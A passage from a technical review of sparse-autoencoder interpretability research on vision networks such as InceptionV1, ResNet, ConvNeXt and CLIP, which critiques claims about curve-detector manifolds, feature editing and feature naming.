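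The features for an animal's place in the picture are surprising, given weight sharing. Such a feature may detect an animal to the left of the current grid position, wherever both are in the image, or it may use the padding around the image to locate the border. The filter sizes and strides of InceptionV1 imply that a unit in the 5×5 branch of mixed4b depends on a square of up to 235 by 235 pixels. This is larger than the whole 224-pixel image, so the unit can receive information about the border. Moving the same animal across a plain background would distinguish the two explanations. If the feature detects relative position, its heatmap would move with the animal. If it uses the padding, it would switch off when the animal reached the other side.

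Bozoukov also argues that the specialisation is consistent from layer to layer. Part of the evidence is a proposed circuit that links features concentrated in the 5×5 branches of successive layers. The rest comes from UMAP, which plots high-dimensional vectors on a flat map, generally placing similar ones close together. In the maps for mixed4b and mixed4c, the animal features form similar rings around the others. This resemblance is at most suggestive, because two maps can have similar shapes without containing corresponding features.

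The shares are moderate. One mixed4c feature, for animals near the bottom of the image, has about 40% of its norm in the 5×5 branch, and Bozoukov counts it as specialised. That is about three times the even share if the norm is a sum of weights, but barely above the even share of 35% if it is a Euclidean length. Most of the animal-part features in mixed4d have shares between 40% and 60%, which Bozoukov takes to mean that the 5×5 branch represents most animal features. If the norm is Euclidean, a 50% share is only a quarter of the squared weight.

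ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, so animal features are probably common in every branch of these layers. Finding them in the 5×5 branch shows specialisation only if they are less common elsewhere. Bozoukov gives examples to show a general trend and doesn't classify all the features, so the paper can't provide this comparison. A fairer test would have someone label a random sample of features from the whole layer without knowing their shares, and then compare the average share of animal features with that of the rest. The mixed4a dictionary alone has 8,192 features, but labelling a few hundred per layer would be manageable.

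### mixed5b, the last layer

Gorton wrote a 2024 blog post about SAEs trained on mixed5b, the last layer before the network averages over positions and classifies the image. Bozoukov cites the post for interpretable features extracted from polysemantic neurons and a circuit between mixed5a and mixed5b. In a later paper on group crosscoders, Gorton describes the representations in mixed5b as higher-level and cleaner than those in mixed3b, where an ordinary SAE's features don't separate as clearly into families.

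Gorton also made preliminary measurements of the branches in two later layers, mixed4e and mixed5b. In mixed5b, a small fraction of features are highly concentrated in the 5×5 branch, while most are more spread out. The distribution in mixed4e looks more like the one in mixed3b. Gorton suggests that the concentrated features may reveal specialisation that superposition had hidden from people who looked only at neurons, but leaves the question of what those features respond to for future work.

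## Continuous families of features and the symmetries of the image

A curve can have any orientation, but each SAE feature has only one decoder direction, so an SAE needs several features to cover all orientations. It isn't obvious how many. If the number depends mainly on the SAE's size and training objective, counting "missing" curve detectors reveals little about InceptionV1.

As a curve in an image rotates through 360 degrees, its activation vector traces a closed path in channel space. Researchers call such a continuous set of activation vectors a *feature manifold*. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the word "manifold" is partly convention and partly hope, because it is still unclear whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

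### Covering a circle with separate directions

The simplest closed path is a circle. Suppose a curve at orientation θ produces the vector (cos θ, sin θ), and a dictionary has n unit vectors evenly spaced around the circle. If only one feature can be active at a time, the best choice is the nearest unit vector, which is at most 180°/n away. The reconstruction misses the part of the vector perpendicular to this direction, so the worst squared error is sin²(180°/n).

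| Dictionary features | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 48 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Adding features always helps, but by less and less. Each doubling removes about three quarters of the remaining error.

If two features can be active at once, four are enough for an exact reconstruction: (1, 0), (0, 1) and their opposites, which are necessary because feature activations can't be negative. But an L1 penalty still favours adding more directions, because the penalty is smaller when a curve is represented by one feature aligned with it than by two in combination, as in the earlier example of a snout and an ear.

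Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small, fixed group of features accounts for the whole manifold, and the four-feature dictionary comes close to this. In *shattering*, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, and few are active together. In *dilution*, many redundant features overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole. They found mostly dilution in SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. These SAEs reached their best reconstruction of a manifold only with many more features than the manifold had dimensions.

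### How an SAE divides its features between common and rare patterns

A feature that covers a slightly narrower range of curves is unavailable for anything else. Michaud and colleagues treat this as an allocation problem. Suppose that pattern i occurs in a share p_i of activation vectors, and that the SAE assigns n_i of its N features to it. If L_i(n_i) is the average loss on that pattern, training minimises

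$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The model assumes that each dictionary feature helps represent only one pattern and that different patterns occupy perpendicular parts of activation space. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features violate the second assumption.

If each pattern is simply present or absent, one feature per pattern is enough, and an SAE would learn the N most common patterns. On a manifold, each additional feature still reduces the loss a little, and a small improvement on a common pattern can reduce the total loss more than a large improvement on a rare one. Suppose that curves are 10,000 times as common as some rare pattern of the same strength. Another curve feature then reduces the total loss more if it lowers the average loss on curves by more than 1/10,000 of the amount that a first feature for the rare pattern would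 lower the average loss on that pattern. On the circle above, with one active feature and no penalty, this is true up to about 40 curve features, after which adding a feature for the rare pattern reduces the total loss more.

To generalise this, Michaud and colleagues assume two power laws. The frequency of the i-th most common pattern is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each pattern is proportional to n^−β. If α is less than β, the number of patterns an SAE learns grows in proportion to its size. If β is less than α, the number grows only as

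$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with 100 times as many features would learn only 25 times as many patterns. Most of the extra features would go to the common manifolds.

Michaud and colleagues also solved the model numerically with α at 0.5 and a single manifold, which was the most common pattern. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million patterns. Since every other pattern needs just one feature, about 97 million features went to the manifold.

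Whether this happens in practice depends on α and β, which are unknown. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres and found a β of about 0.05 for spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions. For some of these spheres, an SAE could use at least 10,000 features before the loss levelled off. The circle is much less of a problem because its error falls roughly as 1/n², so β is about 2. Orientation alone is therefore unlikely to take up a whole dictionary, although curves also vary in radius and other properties.

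The SAEs also stopped dividing the circle when the strength of the input varied. In this setting, the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, for spheres as well as circles. The SAEs had probably learned a set of axes, with one feature for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative. Michaud and colleagues consider this setting more realistic and say it is probably the strongest argument against their own worry.

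Michaud and colleagues' estimates of α are more speculative. The scaling laws of language models suggest a value between 0.07 and 0.34. For another estimate, they take the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a published collection trained on language models, and rank each SAE's features by how often they activate. Frequency falls as a power of rank, with an exponent between 0.57 and 0.74, from which they infer that α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. But in their formula this exponent is 1 + α, so α would be negative. They leave open whether real SAEs waste features on common manifolds.

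Michaud and colleagues looked for signs in InceptionV1 that many features divide up one low-dimensional manifold. Such features should have decoder directions nearly parallel to those of their neighbours. With 24 features on a circle, for example, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97. In an SAE with 7,680 features trained on all of mixed3b, a meaningful fraction of features had a very similar nearest neighbour. This was much rarer in Gemma Scope. In the one Gemma Scope SAE they examined more closely, the most extreme cases had dead features as their nearest neighbours.

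The InceptionV1 result is consistent with tiling, but the similar features could also be duplicates. An L1 penalty barely discourages duplicates, because two identical features at strength 0.5 incur the same penalty as one at strength 1. Tuning curves would distinguish the two, since duplicates respond to the same orientations and tiles to adjacent ones. Features with low similarity could still share a manifold. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, decoder similarity was a poor guide to which features belonged together, while statistics on which features activate together, or rarely do, worked much better.

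### Matching features by rotation and reflection

An SAE's dictionary is a plain list, so it doesn't record that two curve features respond to the same pattern at different angles. Families of such features exist because InceptionV1 has partly learned *equivariance* to rotation, meaning that rotating the image changes the activations in a simple, predictable way. Convolution guarantees this for shifts of the image but not for rotations. *Curve Detectors* (2020) describes neurons that respond in turn as a curve rotates, and the Circuits researchers found several such families by hand.

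Gorton developed the *group crosscoder* to find them automatically. A crosscoder is a type of SAE that reconstructs several activation vectors from one code. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it to match features across layers or models. Gorton applies it to transformed copies of the same image:

1. Make 32 versions of the image: 16 rotations, spaced 22.5 degrees apart, and a mirrored version of each.
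2. Choose a position in the original image's mixed3b feature map, and find the same point of the picture in the other 31 feature maps.
3. Join the 32 activation vectors, each with 480 numbers, into a single vector of 15,360 numbers.
4. Give the encoder only the 480 numbers from the original image, and train the decoder to reconstruct all 32 vectors from the resulting code.

The loss is the squared error over all 32 vectors plus the same L1 penalty as in Gorton's ordinary SAEs. Since the encoder uses only the original image, feature visualisation works as it does for an ordinary SAE.

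Each feature's decoder direction now consists of 32 blocks of 480 numbers. One block describes how mixed3b responds to the feature's pattern in the original image, and another describes the response when the image is rotated by 22.5 degrees. If two features detect the same curve at orientations 90 degrees apart, they should have the same blocks, shifted by four places.

To compare two features, Gorton rearranges the blocks of one in each of the 32 ways that correspond to a rotation or reflection, and takes the highest cosine similarity. A rotation shifts the blocks around within the rotated half and within the mirrored half. A reflection swaps the two halves and reverses the order in one of them.

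Gorton then plotted the features with UMAP, using this similarity measure. They formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families the Circuits researchers had proposed. Some clusters also had an internal order. The "divots and corners" cluster, for example, ranged from angular to curved shapes. An ordinary SAE trained on all of mixed3b also had structure within families such as the curve detectors, but less clear boundaries between them.

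The comparison isn't quite fair, because for the ordinary SAE Gorton used plain cosine similarity, which treats two orientations of one pattern as different patterns. The clearer clusters may therefore come partly from the similarity measure rather than the new dictionary. Gorton describes a fairer method, which is to record an ordinary SAE's activations on all the transformed images and rearrange those instead, but the paper doesn't include results for it.

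The blocks also show the symmetry of a single feature. Gorton compared each block with every other block of the same feature, for three features with decreasing curvature. For the curve detectors, rotated blocks matched only after a full turn. For a line feature, f/295, they also matched after half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down. These symmetries of curves and lines were already known, so the result mainly confirms that the method works. The same comparison could show the symmetry of a feature that nobody has described.

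Group crosscoders still assume one direction per feature and add information about how the features are related. But the researcher has to choose the transformations in advance and be able to apply them to any photograph. Applying them is easy for rotation and perhaps for colour, but hard for properties such as the direction a dog is facing.

### Features with several dimensions

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) drops the assumption of one direction per feature. In a *block-sparse featurizer*, a feature is a small subspace with b directions, called a block. (These blocks are unrelated to the 32 blocks in a group crosscoder.) The reconstruction is

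$$\hat{x} = \sum_g \sum_{j=1}^{b} z_{gj}\, d_{gj}$$

where block g has the directions d_gj and the coordinates z_gj. The featurizer calculates the norm of each block's coordinates, keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. There is no ReLU, so coordinates can be negative.

For the circle, a single block with two directions is enough. A curve at orientation θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), which reproduce its vector exactly, whereas an SAE with 24 features and one active at a time had a squared error of up to 0.02. The norm of the coordinates is 1 at every orientation and doubles if the curve's response is twice as strong, so it measures how strongly a curve is present. Their angle gives the curve's orientation.

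A block's individual coordinates have no meaning of their own. If both axes in the example were rotated by 30 degrees, the coordinates would change, but the norm and the reconstruction would stay the same. The researchers therefore interpret a block by applying PCA to its contributions, which gives axes ordered by how much the contributions vary along each.

*Structuring Sparsity* proposes three versions of the method. The InceptionV1 test uses the *Grassmannian* version, in which the directions within a block are perpendicular and have length 1. Its encoder is the transpose of the decoder, multiplied by one learned number. Another version trains the encoder separately, and the third replaces the fixed number of active blocks with a penalty on their norms.

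This approach also offers an explanation for tiling. If an SAE can have only a few active features, representing a manifold exactly takes one of them for each dimension. The SAE can keep fewer features active by approximating a short stretch with a single feature and using other features elsewhere. Tiling has no such advantage in a block-sparse featurizer, because a block counts once regardless of how many of its directions are in use.

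On synthetic data that fit the method's assumptions, made of sums of known shapes such as circles and spheres, the block-sparse featurizers explained 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. On the vision transformer DINOv3, blocks gave a shorter overall description of the activations than single directions did, and blocks of two to four dimensions worked best. *Structuring Sparsity* doesn't report this measurement for InceptionV1, where its evidence comes from the curve detectors.

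### The curve block in InceptionV1

For this test, the featurizer had blocks of 16 dimensions, many more than a circle needs. When the researchers ran drawn curves through InceptionV1, one block was active at every orientation, while each neuron and each TopK feature covered only a narrow range of orientations.

They then examined how the block used its 16 dimensions. As a drawn curve turns, the block's contribution m(θ) follows a closed path, which one can write as a sum of waves, or *Fourier modes*:

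$$m(\theta) = \bar{m} + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \left(a_\omega \cos \omega\theta + b_\omega \sin \omega\theta\right)$$

Here m̄ is the average contribution, and a_ω and b_ω are vectors. The ω = 1 mode repeats once per full turn, so it distinguishes all orientations. The ω = 2 mode repeats every 180 degrees, so it is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees. The ω = 3 mode repeats every 120 degrees. A plain circle would have only the first mode. In the curve block, the first three modes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

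Any closed path can be written as a sum of Fourier modes, so finding several modes is not in itself evidence of structure. The appendix therefore includes a *null baseline*. The researchers kept the ω = 1 part of the network's response to the curves, replaced the rest with random noise of the same total size, and passed the result through the same block. The last row of this table is not from the paper and is explained below.

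| Share of variance | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to the curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Baseline: first mode plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Separate bell-shaped detectors (calculated) | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

The second and third modes nearly disappear in the baseline, so the researchers conclude that they come from InceptionV1, not from noise or the featurizer. This is convincing, particularly because the raw response contains even more of these modes.

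However, the baseline only rules out noise. It doesn't consider whether a set of ordinary curve detectors would produce the same modes. In the earlier example of curve neurons A and B, the tuning curves were bells with a width σ of 20 degrees, which roughly fits the real neurons. For any number of such neurons, the share of mode ω is proportional to

$$e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2}$$

with σ in radians (0.35). This holds whatever the neurons' preferred orientations are, as long as their tuning curves have the same height and width. The resulting shares, in the last row of the table, are close to those of the network's raw response. The higher modes are therefore about what one would expect from the separate, bell-shaped tuning curves that the Circuits researchers had already measured. They don't show that InceptionV1 represents orientation in some additional way.

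Fel, Kowal and Byun's blog post about the paper, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, also uses the modes to explain an older observation. The responses of some families of curve-related neurons repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360, and the post describes these neurons as reading the second mode. This description is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the network has such neurons, because any response that repeats every 180 degrees consists only of even-numbered modes by definition.

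### Are the detectors fragments of one manifold?

*Structuring Sparsity* concludes that both the neurons and the SAE features represent one continuous manifold in separate pieces. This describes the geometry correctly, but it would be true of almost any set of curve detectors. If the detectors' tuning curves are smooth and overlap, rotating a curve in the image through a full turn must trace a continuous closed path through activation space.

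The block's coverage of every orientation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a block with 16 dimensions has room for all ten curve neurons in mixed3b, each on its own axis. A block built by hand from those ten channels would also respond to curves at every orientation, though less strongly at orientations between those the neurons prefer. The grouping itself is more informative, because training put these directions in the same block without any labels for curves or orientations. This suggests that grouping them helps reconstruction, at least when every block has 16 dimensions to fill.

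The paper calls the large number of SAE curve features "an artifact of the featurizer—not a property of the network". This is plausible for the number of features and their exact orientations, given how SAEs behave on circles. An SAE artifact can't explain the neurons, which formed while InceptionV1 was learning to classify images, without any SAE. The ReLU also makes the network's channels a privileged basis, whereas the axes within a block are arbitrary.

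The higher modes also make it more reasonable to use separate directions for different orientations than it would be on a plain circle. On a circle, curves 60 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.5. For the curve block, their average similarity, measured from the centre of the path, is about 0.05. This is the sum of the shares in the table, each multiplied by cos(60° × ω). Curves 60 degrees apart therefore overlap very little, and it is natural to describe each with its own feature.

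Separate features can also represent two curves at the same position. On a plain circle, curves at 0 and 90 degrees add up to (1, 1), the same vector as a single curve at 45 degrees with a strength of 1.41. The second mode resolves this ambiguity because the two curves cancel in it, while the single curve leaves a nonzero value. A block with several modes can therefore hold more than one orientation at once, but its vector then no longer corresponds to a single orientation.

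Photographs could help decide which description fits better, because they contain corners, crossings and double curves, whereas a drawing of one turning curve always produces a closed path. If the block's contributions on photographs stay near that path, apart from differences in strength, a single continuous orientation is a good summary. If they are often sums of distant points on the path, the network has something more like a set of detectors that can be active together.

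Separate features are also easier to work with. Each has its own dataset examples and a single strength, and one number can describe the connection between two of them, whereas the connection between two 16-dimensional blocks takes 256. Fel and colleagues concede that straight lines are about as simple as building blocks can be and have taken SAEs quite far. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* also calls SAEs valuable for breaking models into features at scale. According to Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry*, no single SAE feature covers a whole curved manifold, but a group of features can reconstruct it. One could therefore train an ordinary SAE and group its features afterwards, though Bhalla and colleagues find this unreliable when features respond to several things.

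The block-sparse featurizers, the paper by Michaud and colleagues, and the paper by Bhalla and colleagues all come from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Tom McGrath is an author of all three papers, and *Structuring Sparsity* shares many more authors with the paper by Bhalla and colleagues. The three papers' agreement about manifolds is therefore not independent confirmation.

### What this changes about the missing detectors

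If orientation is continuous, there is no fixed number of curve detectors for an SAE to find. A larger dictionary or a different penalty might produce more features, or features at slightly different orientations, from the same network. The features Gorton found in the gaps between the neurons' orientations are still useful evidence that mixed3b's activations distinguish curves at those orientations. But it makes more sense to measure how accurately a curve's orientation can be read from the activations, and whether that accuracy drops in the gaps.

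An SAE could learn some extra curve features without tiling the continuous manifold with ever smaller arcs. Each Fourier mode normally takes up two dimensions, so the four largest modes take up eight. If SAEs level off at about two features per dimension, as in Michaud and colleagues' more realistic setting, they would learn around 16 curve features, which is more than the ten neurons.

It is also unclear how the block covers the orientations in the gaps between the curve neurons. Its information about them could come from the neighbouring curve neurons or from other channels, and its weights could help show which. If nearly all of its response in the gaps comes from the ten curve neurons, the missing detectors are interpolations. If other channels contribute much of the response, the neuron catalogue is incomplete.

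A block also allows a more precise intervention than removing one feature. For example, one could show InceptionV1 a curve at an orientation that a neuron prefers, subtract the block's contribution, and add its contribution for a curve at an orientation between two neurons' preferred ones. If the network uses the block to represent orientation, mixed4a should respond as it does to a real curve at that intermediate orientation. Repeating the experiment while changing only the ten curve neurons would show how much the other channels matter.

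## Dictionaries for ResNets and other convolutional networks

Most detailed results on dictionaries for convolutional classifiers come from one network, InceptionV1. Researchers have also trained SAEs on ResNets, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet. These networks pass information between layers differently, so researchers first have to decide where to attach the SAE.

### Attachment points in residual networks

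The original ResNet applies a ReLU after adding a block's correction F(x) to its input x, so the full formula for the block's output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + F(x))$$

An SAE can be attached inside the block, to the layers that compute F. The last blocks of ResNet-50, for example, reduce 2,048 channels to 512, apply a 3×3 convolution and expand the result back to 2,048. A dictionary for those 512 channels describes what the block computes, but it will miss features from earlier blocks that only pass through the shortcut.

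After a residual block adds its shortcut, the activation vector contains everything later blocks can use. The shortcut usually copies each channel to the same channel of the next block, so one feature can appear in the dictionaries for several blocks in a row. Finding a feature after block 10 therefore doesn't show that block 10 computed it.

The third place is after global pooling. Only the classifier's final weights follow, which makes it easy to calculate how a change in the code affects each class's score.

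The ReLU after the addition makes a ResNet's channels a privileged basis, as they are in InceptionV1, which matters when comparing features with channels. Suppose that x + F(x) is (1, −1). The ReLU turns this into (1, 0). If the network applied the ReLU in axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector would be (1.41, 0), which the ReLU would leave unchanged, and rotating it back would give (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the axes. The ResNet's global pooling averages each channel separately and keeps the same axes. Transformers also add each block's output to a running total, but they apply no ReLU to the total, so its axes have no special status.

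ConvNeXt has no ReLU after the addition, so its running total can be negative, and nothing sets a channel to zero when a feature is absent. The channel axes are still special because each block starts with a *depthwise* convolution, which applies a separate filter to every channel, and scrambling the channels would mix up these filters. The block's non-linear step, a smoother function called GELU, acts on a temporary layer with four times as many channels, so one might expect the units there to be more readable.

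### Editing a ResNet-18 after pooling

Flovik used SALVE to edit a ResNet-18 with 512 pooled channels. The network was trained on ImageNet and then on Imagenette, which has ten classes, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps.

SALVE's autoencoder has an L1 penalty but no ReLU, so its features can be positive or negative. Its encoder is therefore linear, which limits what it can separate. In the earlier two-channel layer, a car's vector was 0.6 times a snout's plus 0.8 times an ear's. Ignoring the constants, a linear encoder must give the car a code that is 0.6 times the snout's plus 0.8 times the ear's. If a snout and an ear each activate one feature, a car activates both, and no feature can respond only to cars. The autoencoder can find better axes, but it can't separate features in superposition. With 512 channels and ten classes, there may be little superposition.

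To connect features with classes, Flovik averages the code over all images of a class and ranks the features by the size of their averages. Features that are rarely active or vary in sign have averages near zero. On Imagenette, a single feature dominates each class. For the golf ball class, weaker features respond to the ball's surface texture and to parts of the club.

Grad-FAM, Flovik's gradient-based heatmap method, weights each channel of a feature map by how much it affects the feature, then sums the channels. For the last feature map, this gives the same result, up to scale and sign, as applying the encoder without its constant term at every position. The results match because the encoder is linear, so encoding the average over positions is the same as averaging the codes. With a ReLU, a feature could be active at one position but inactive for the average.

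The edit multiplies each weight w_ij, from channel j to class i, by a factor that depends on the chosen feature:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1 \pm \alpha |c_j|)$$

Here c_j is the feature's decoder weight on channel j, and α is the strength of the edit. The minus sign suppresses the feature and the plus sign enhances it. With suppression at α = 2, a channel with |c_j| = 0.3 keeps 40% of its weight, and one with |c_j| ≥ 0.5 loses all of it. The edit applies to every class, so it harms any class that relies on the same channels. It also ignores the sign of c_j, so it is a better test of which channels a feature uses than of its exact learned direction.

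Suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero but barely affected the other classes. The network classified a picture with both a church and a golf ball as "church". Suppressing the church feature or enhancing the golf ball feature changed the prediction to "golf ball".

However, this test is easy after pooling, because only a linear classifier follows. Flovik compared SALVE with *activation steering*, which adds a multiple of a decoder direction to the pooled vector, and found much the same effect. Steering at this point shifts each class's score by a fixed amount, so lowering the classifier's constant term for "church" by hand would give the same result without a dictionary. A version of the weight-editing method ROME that Flovik based on a single image suppressed the class equally well.

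A feature for towers is active on both churches and tower-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered the accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed the accuracy on churches, which have other recognisable parts such as steeples and stained glass. Enhancing it raised the accuracy on petrol pumps and slightly lowered the accuracy on chain saws, so the classifier seems to use towers as evidence against chain saws.

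Flovik also calculates how strongly one has to suppress a feature before a class's score, without its constant, falls to zero. For moderate edits, this threshold is approximately

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} x_j}{\sum_j |c_j|\, w_{ij} x_j}$$

where x_j is the pooled value of channel j. Flovik interprets a low threshold as heavy reliance on the feature. But doubling the length of the decoder direction doubles every |c_j| and halves the threshold, and the autoencoder doesn't fix these lengths. Differences between classes may therefore come partly from the dictionary. Rescaling every decoder direction to length 1 would remove this problem.

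Ten autoencoders with different random starting points learned different features but produced nearly identical suppression curves. How the ResNet was trained mattered more. When Flovik trained it on Imagenette in batches of 8 to 16 images, suppression worked for every class. With batches of 64 to 128, it worked fully for only some classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, features overlapped more (one was active on babies, boys and girls), and strong edits had more side effects.

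SALVE's edits change how the classifier combines features, but not how earlier layers compute them. Flovik suggests extending the method to deeper layers. That would be a harder and more useful test, because a changed activation would pass through further convolutions, and shifting a class's constant could no longer reproduce the result.

### Aircraft parts in ConvNeXt

Sharma kept the positions separate. The ConvNeXt-Tiny classifier correctly identifies the aircraft family in 92.2% of test images, and the 8,192-feature dictionary for its last stage explains 99.8% of the variance on the test vectors.

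From the 100 features with the highest average over their 50 strongest positions, Sharma picked eight by hand. They include:

- struts between the wings of biplanes, with 98% of the strongest examples from one family, the DH-82
- fuselage windows on business jets, mostly Gulfstreams
- fuselage windows on airliners, mostly Boeing 737s
- rear landing gear, but only on Boeing 737s, and sometimes the engine region instead

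None of the eight features responds to only one part. Several are also specific to one aircraft family, so "landing gear" is a misleading name for a feature that may represent the underside of a 737.

Sharma tested the features in two ways, by blurring the part of the image where a feature was strongest, and by removing the feature from the code and running the rest of the network. The table shows averages over the eight features. The score is the classifier's raw output for the correct family.

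| Change | Drop in score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the strongest position | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random position | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3×3 area around the strongest position | 4.503 | 22% |
| Blur a random 3×3 area | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Remove the feature at all positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Remove a random feature at all positions | 0.000 | 0% |

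The features clearly point to parts of the image that matter, but the blurring results are weak evidence about any particular feature. A 3×3 area covers nearly a fifth of the grid, and blurring it destroys everything there, including what other features represent. A random area, by comparison, may contain mostly sky.

Removing the feature is a more direct test, and the effects were small. This is partly because the network averages 49 positions before classifying, which limits the influence of a change at one position. Removing the feature everywhere had 14 times the effect of removing it at one position, as if it were equally active at 14 positions.

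Sharma concludes that the evidence for each family is spread over many features. This is plausible, but the dictionary may be causing the spread. Sharma's L1 penalty leaves out the decoder norms, and the paper doesn't mention fixing them, so training could have lowered the penalty by rescaling the code and decoder without making the code sparser. The paper also doesn't give the average number of active features. If hundreds are active at each position, removing one can't have much effect.

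The random control is also too easy to beat, because most of the 8,192 features are probably inactive in a given image, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. A better control would remove another active feature of similar strength. Sharma suggests removing groups of related features, which would show whether they matter together.

### Mammograms and background features

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) applied the method to breast cancer screening. The network was Mammo-CLIP, which was trained on pairs of mammograms and radiology reports and has an EfficientNet-B5 as its image encoder. Nakka trained one SAE on the activations at spatial positions in the last layer, with 16,384 features for 2,048 channels and an L1 penalty. The test was to detect masses and suspicious calcifications in a dataset of about 20,000 mammograms.

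Nakka measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random image with the finding a higher score than a random image without it. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions lowered the AUC by less than 2%. Nakka then ranked the features by their average activation, separately for images with and without the finding. In several cases, keeping only the top 10 features from each group almost restored the original AUC. Removing more than 10 lowered the AUC sharply.

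The dataset also includes boxes marking the findings, so Nakka could check whether the heatmaps pointed to the right place. A feature scores 1 if its heatmap always locates the finding correctly, meaning with an overlap of at least a quarter. In the network fine-tuned to detect masses, the four top-ranked features scored between 0.29 and 0.32, but three of the top ten scored zero. Nakka describes the heatmaps for masses as poorly aligned and those for calcifications as better, but the scores show the opposite. No calcification feature scored above 0.28, and the average over the top ten was also lower than for masses.

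Fine-tuned networks scored higher than the original Mammo-CLIP for both findings. However, Nakka trained the SAE only on the network fine-tuned for calcifications and reused it for the others. The original network's scores may be low partly because the SAE doesn't fit it well.

Feature 15699 was highly active on the background in images with and without calcifications. Nakka takes this as evidence that the network partly relies on irrelevant features. A simpler explanation is that the SAE's decoder, as Nakka writes it, has no constant vector b, so some features have to supply the part that all activation vectors share. Such a feature would be active everywhere, including the background. If its average activation were the same in every image and only pooling and a linear classifier followed, removing it would shift all scores equally and leave the AUC unchanged. Removing feature 15699 alone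 would show whether the network's predictions depend on it.

### Naming the features of CLIP's ResNet-50

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together so that an image and its caption produce similar vectors. One version uses a modified ResNet-50 for images. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained an L1 SAE on this version's final image vectors, using CC3M, a dataset of captioned photographs.

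CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so a decoder direction can be compared directly with the vector for a word. Rao and colleagues named each feature with the closest of the 20,000 most common English words. Their examples include "turquoise", "sunglasses" and "asleep", and the images that activate "asleep" most strongly show several species.

The features' names depend on the vocabulary. Two features were both called "bridge" until the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge", after which each feature matched a different one of the new terms. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon". A reader who saw only these names would probably think the features recognised cities.

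In a user study, people judged the examples for the dictionary features to be more consistent than those for the individual coordinates of CLIP's vector. These coordinates are a weaker baseline than the channels of an ordinary ResNet layer, because there is less reason to expect them to be interpretable. CLIP's final step is linear, and it compares images with text by cosine similarity, which stays the same if both sets of vectors rotate together, so nothing in the comparison favours the original coordinates. Participants also gave low scores to features whose directions were far from every word.

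Rao and colleagues then built a *concept bottleneck model*, which classifies images using only the named features and a linear layer. On ImageNet, it reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's vectors. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the bottleneck reached 53.5% and the linear classifier 53.4%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, where the bottleneck reached 67.5% and the linear classifier 70.3%. These results show that the features keep most of the useful information, but they don't test whether the names are correct, since renaming every feature at random would give the same accuracy.

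A dataset called Waterbirds-100 does test them. In its training images, land birds always appear on land and water birds always on water, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. The test images also include the reverse combinations. Rao and colleagues trained a bottleneck model with five features per class, and then kept or removed the features related to birds:

| Features used | All test images | Land birds on water | Water birds on land |
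|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 71.3% | 57.5% |
| Only bird features | 89.4% | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| No bird features | 60.8% | 28.5% | 28.8% |

Keeping only bird features helped most on images with misleading backgrounds. Without those features, accuracy on these images fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, because the background suggested the wrong class. The features therefore did roughly what their names implied. These results are stronger evidence for the names than a set of matching photographs, although they cover only a few features in a two-class task.

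### Comparing features with brain activity

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, compared dictionary features with brain scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. They trained SAEs on every layer of six image models, including CLIP's ResNet-50. For each *voxel*, a small volume of the brain in the scan, they looked for the feature whose responses to the photographs were most similar to the voxel's.

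The average similarity between a voxel and its most similar feature was 0.231 for CLIP's ResNet-50, about the same as the 0.233 for a CLIP vision transformer. With thousands of photographs per person, chance matches would be much weaker.

Whether sparsity helped is less clear. Mao and colleagues left out the encoder's ReLU for this comparison, so each "feature" was just a weighted sum of the model's activations. They don't report how well the original channels match the voxels. If single channels, or random mixtures of them, matched nearly as well, the result would reflect the network more than the dictionary.

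### InceptionV1 findings in other networks

The table compares these studies with Gorton's work on InceptionV1.

| Study | Network | Layer | Vectors per image | Dictionary size | Sparsity | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton | InceptionV1 | five early layers | 10 positions | 128 to 1,024 | L1 | tuning curves |
| Flovik | ResNet-18 | after pooling | one | not given | L1, no ReLU | editing weights |
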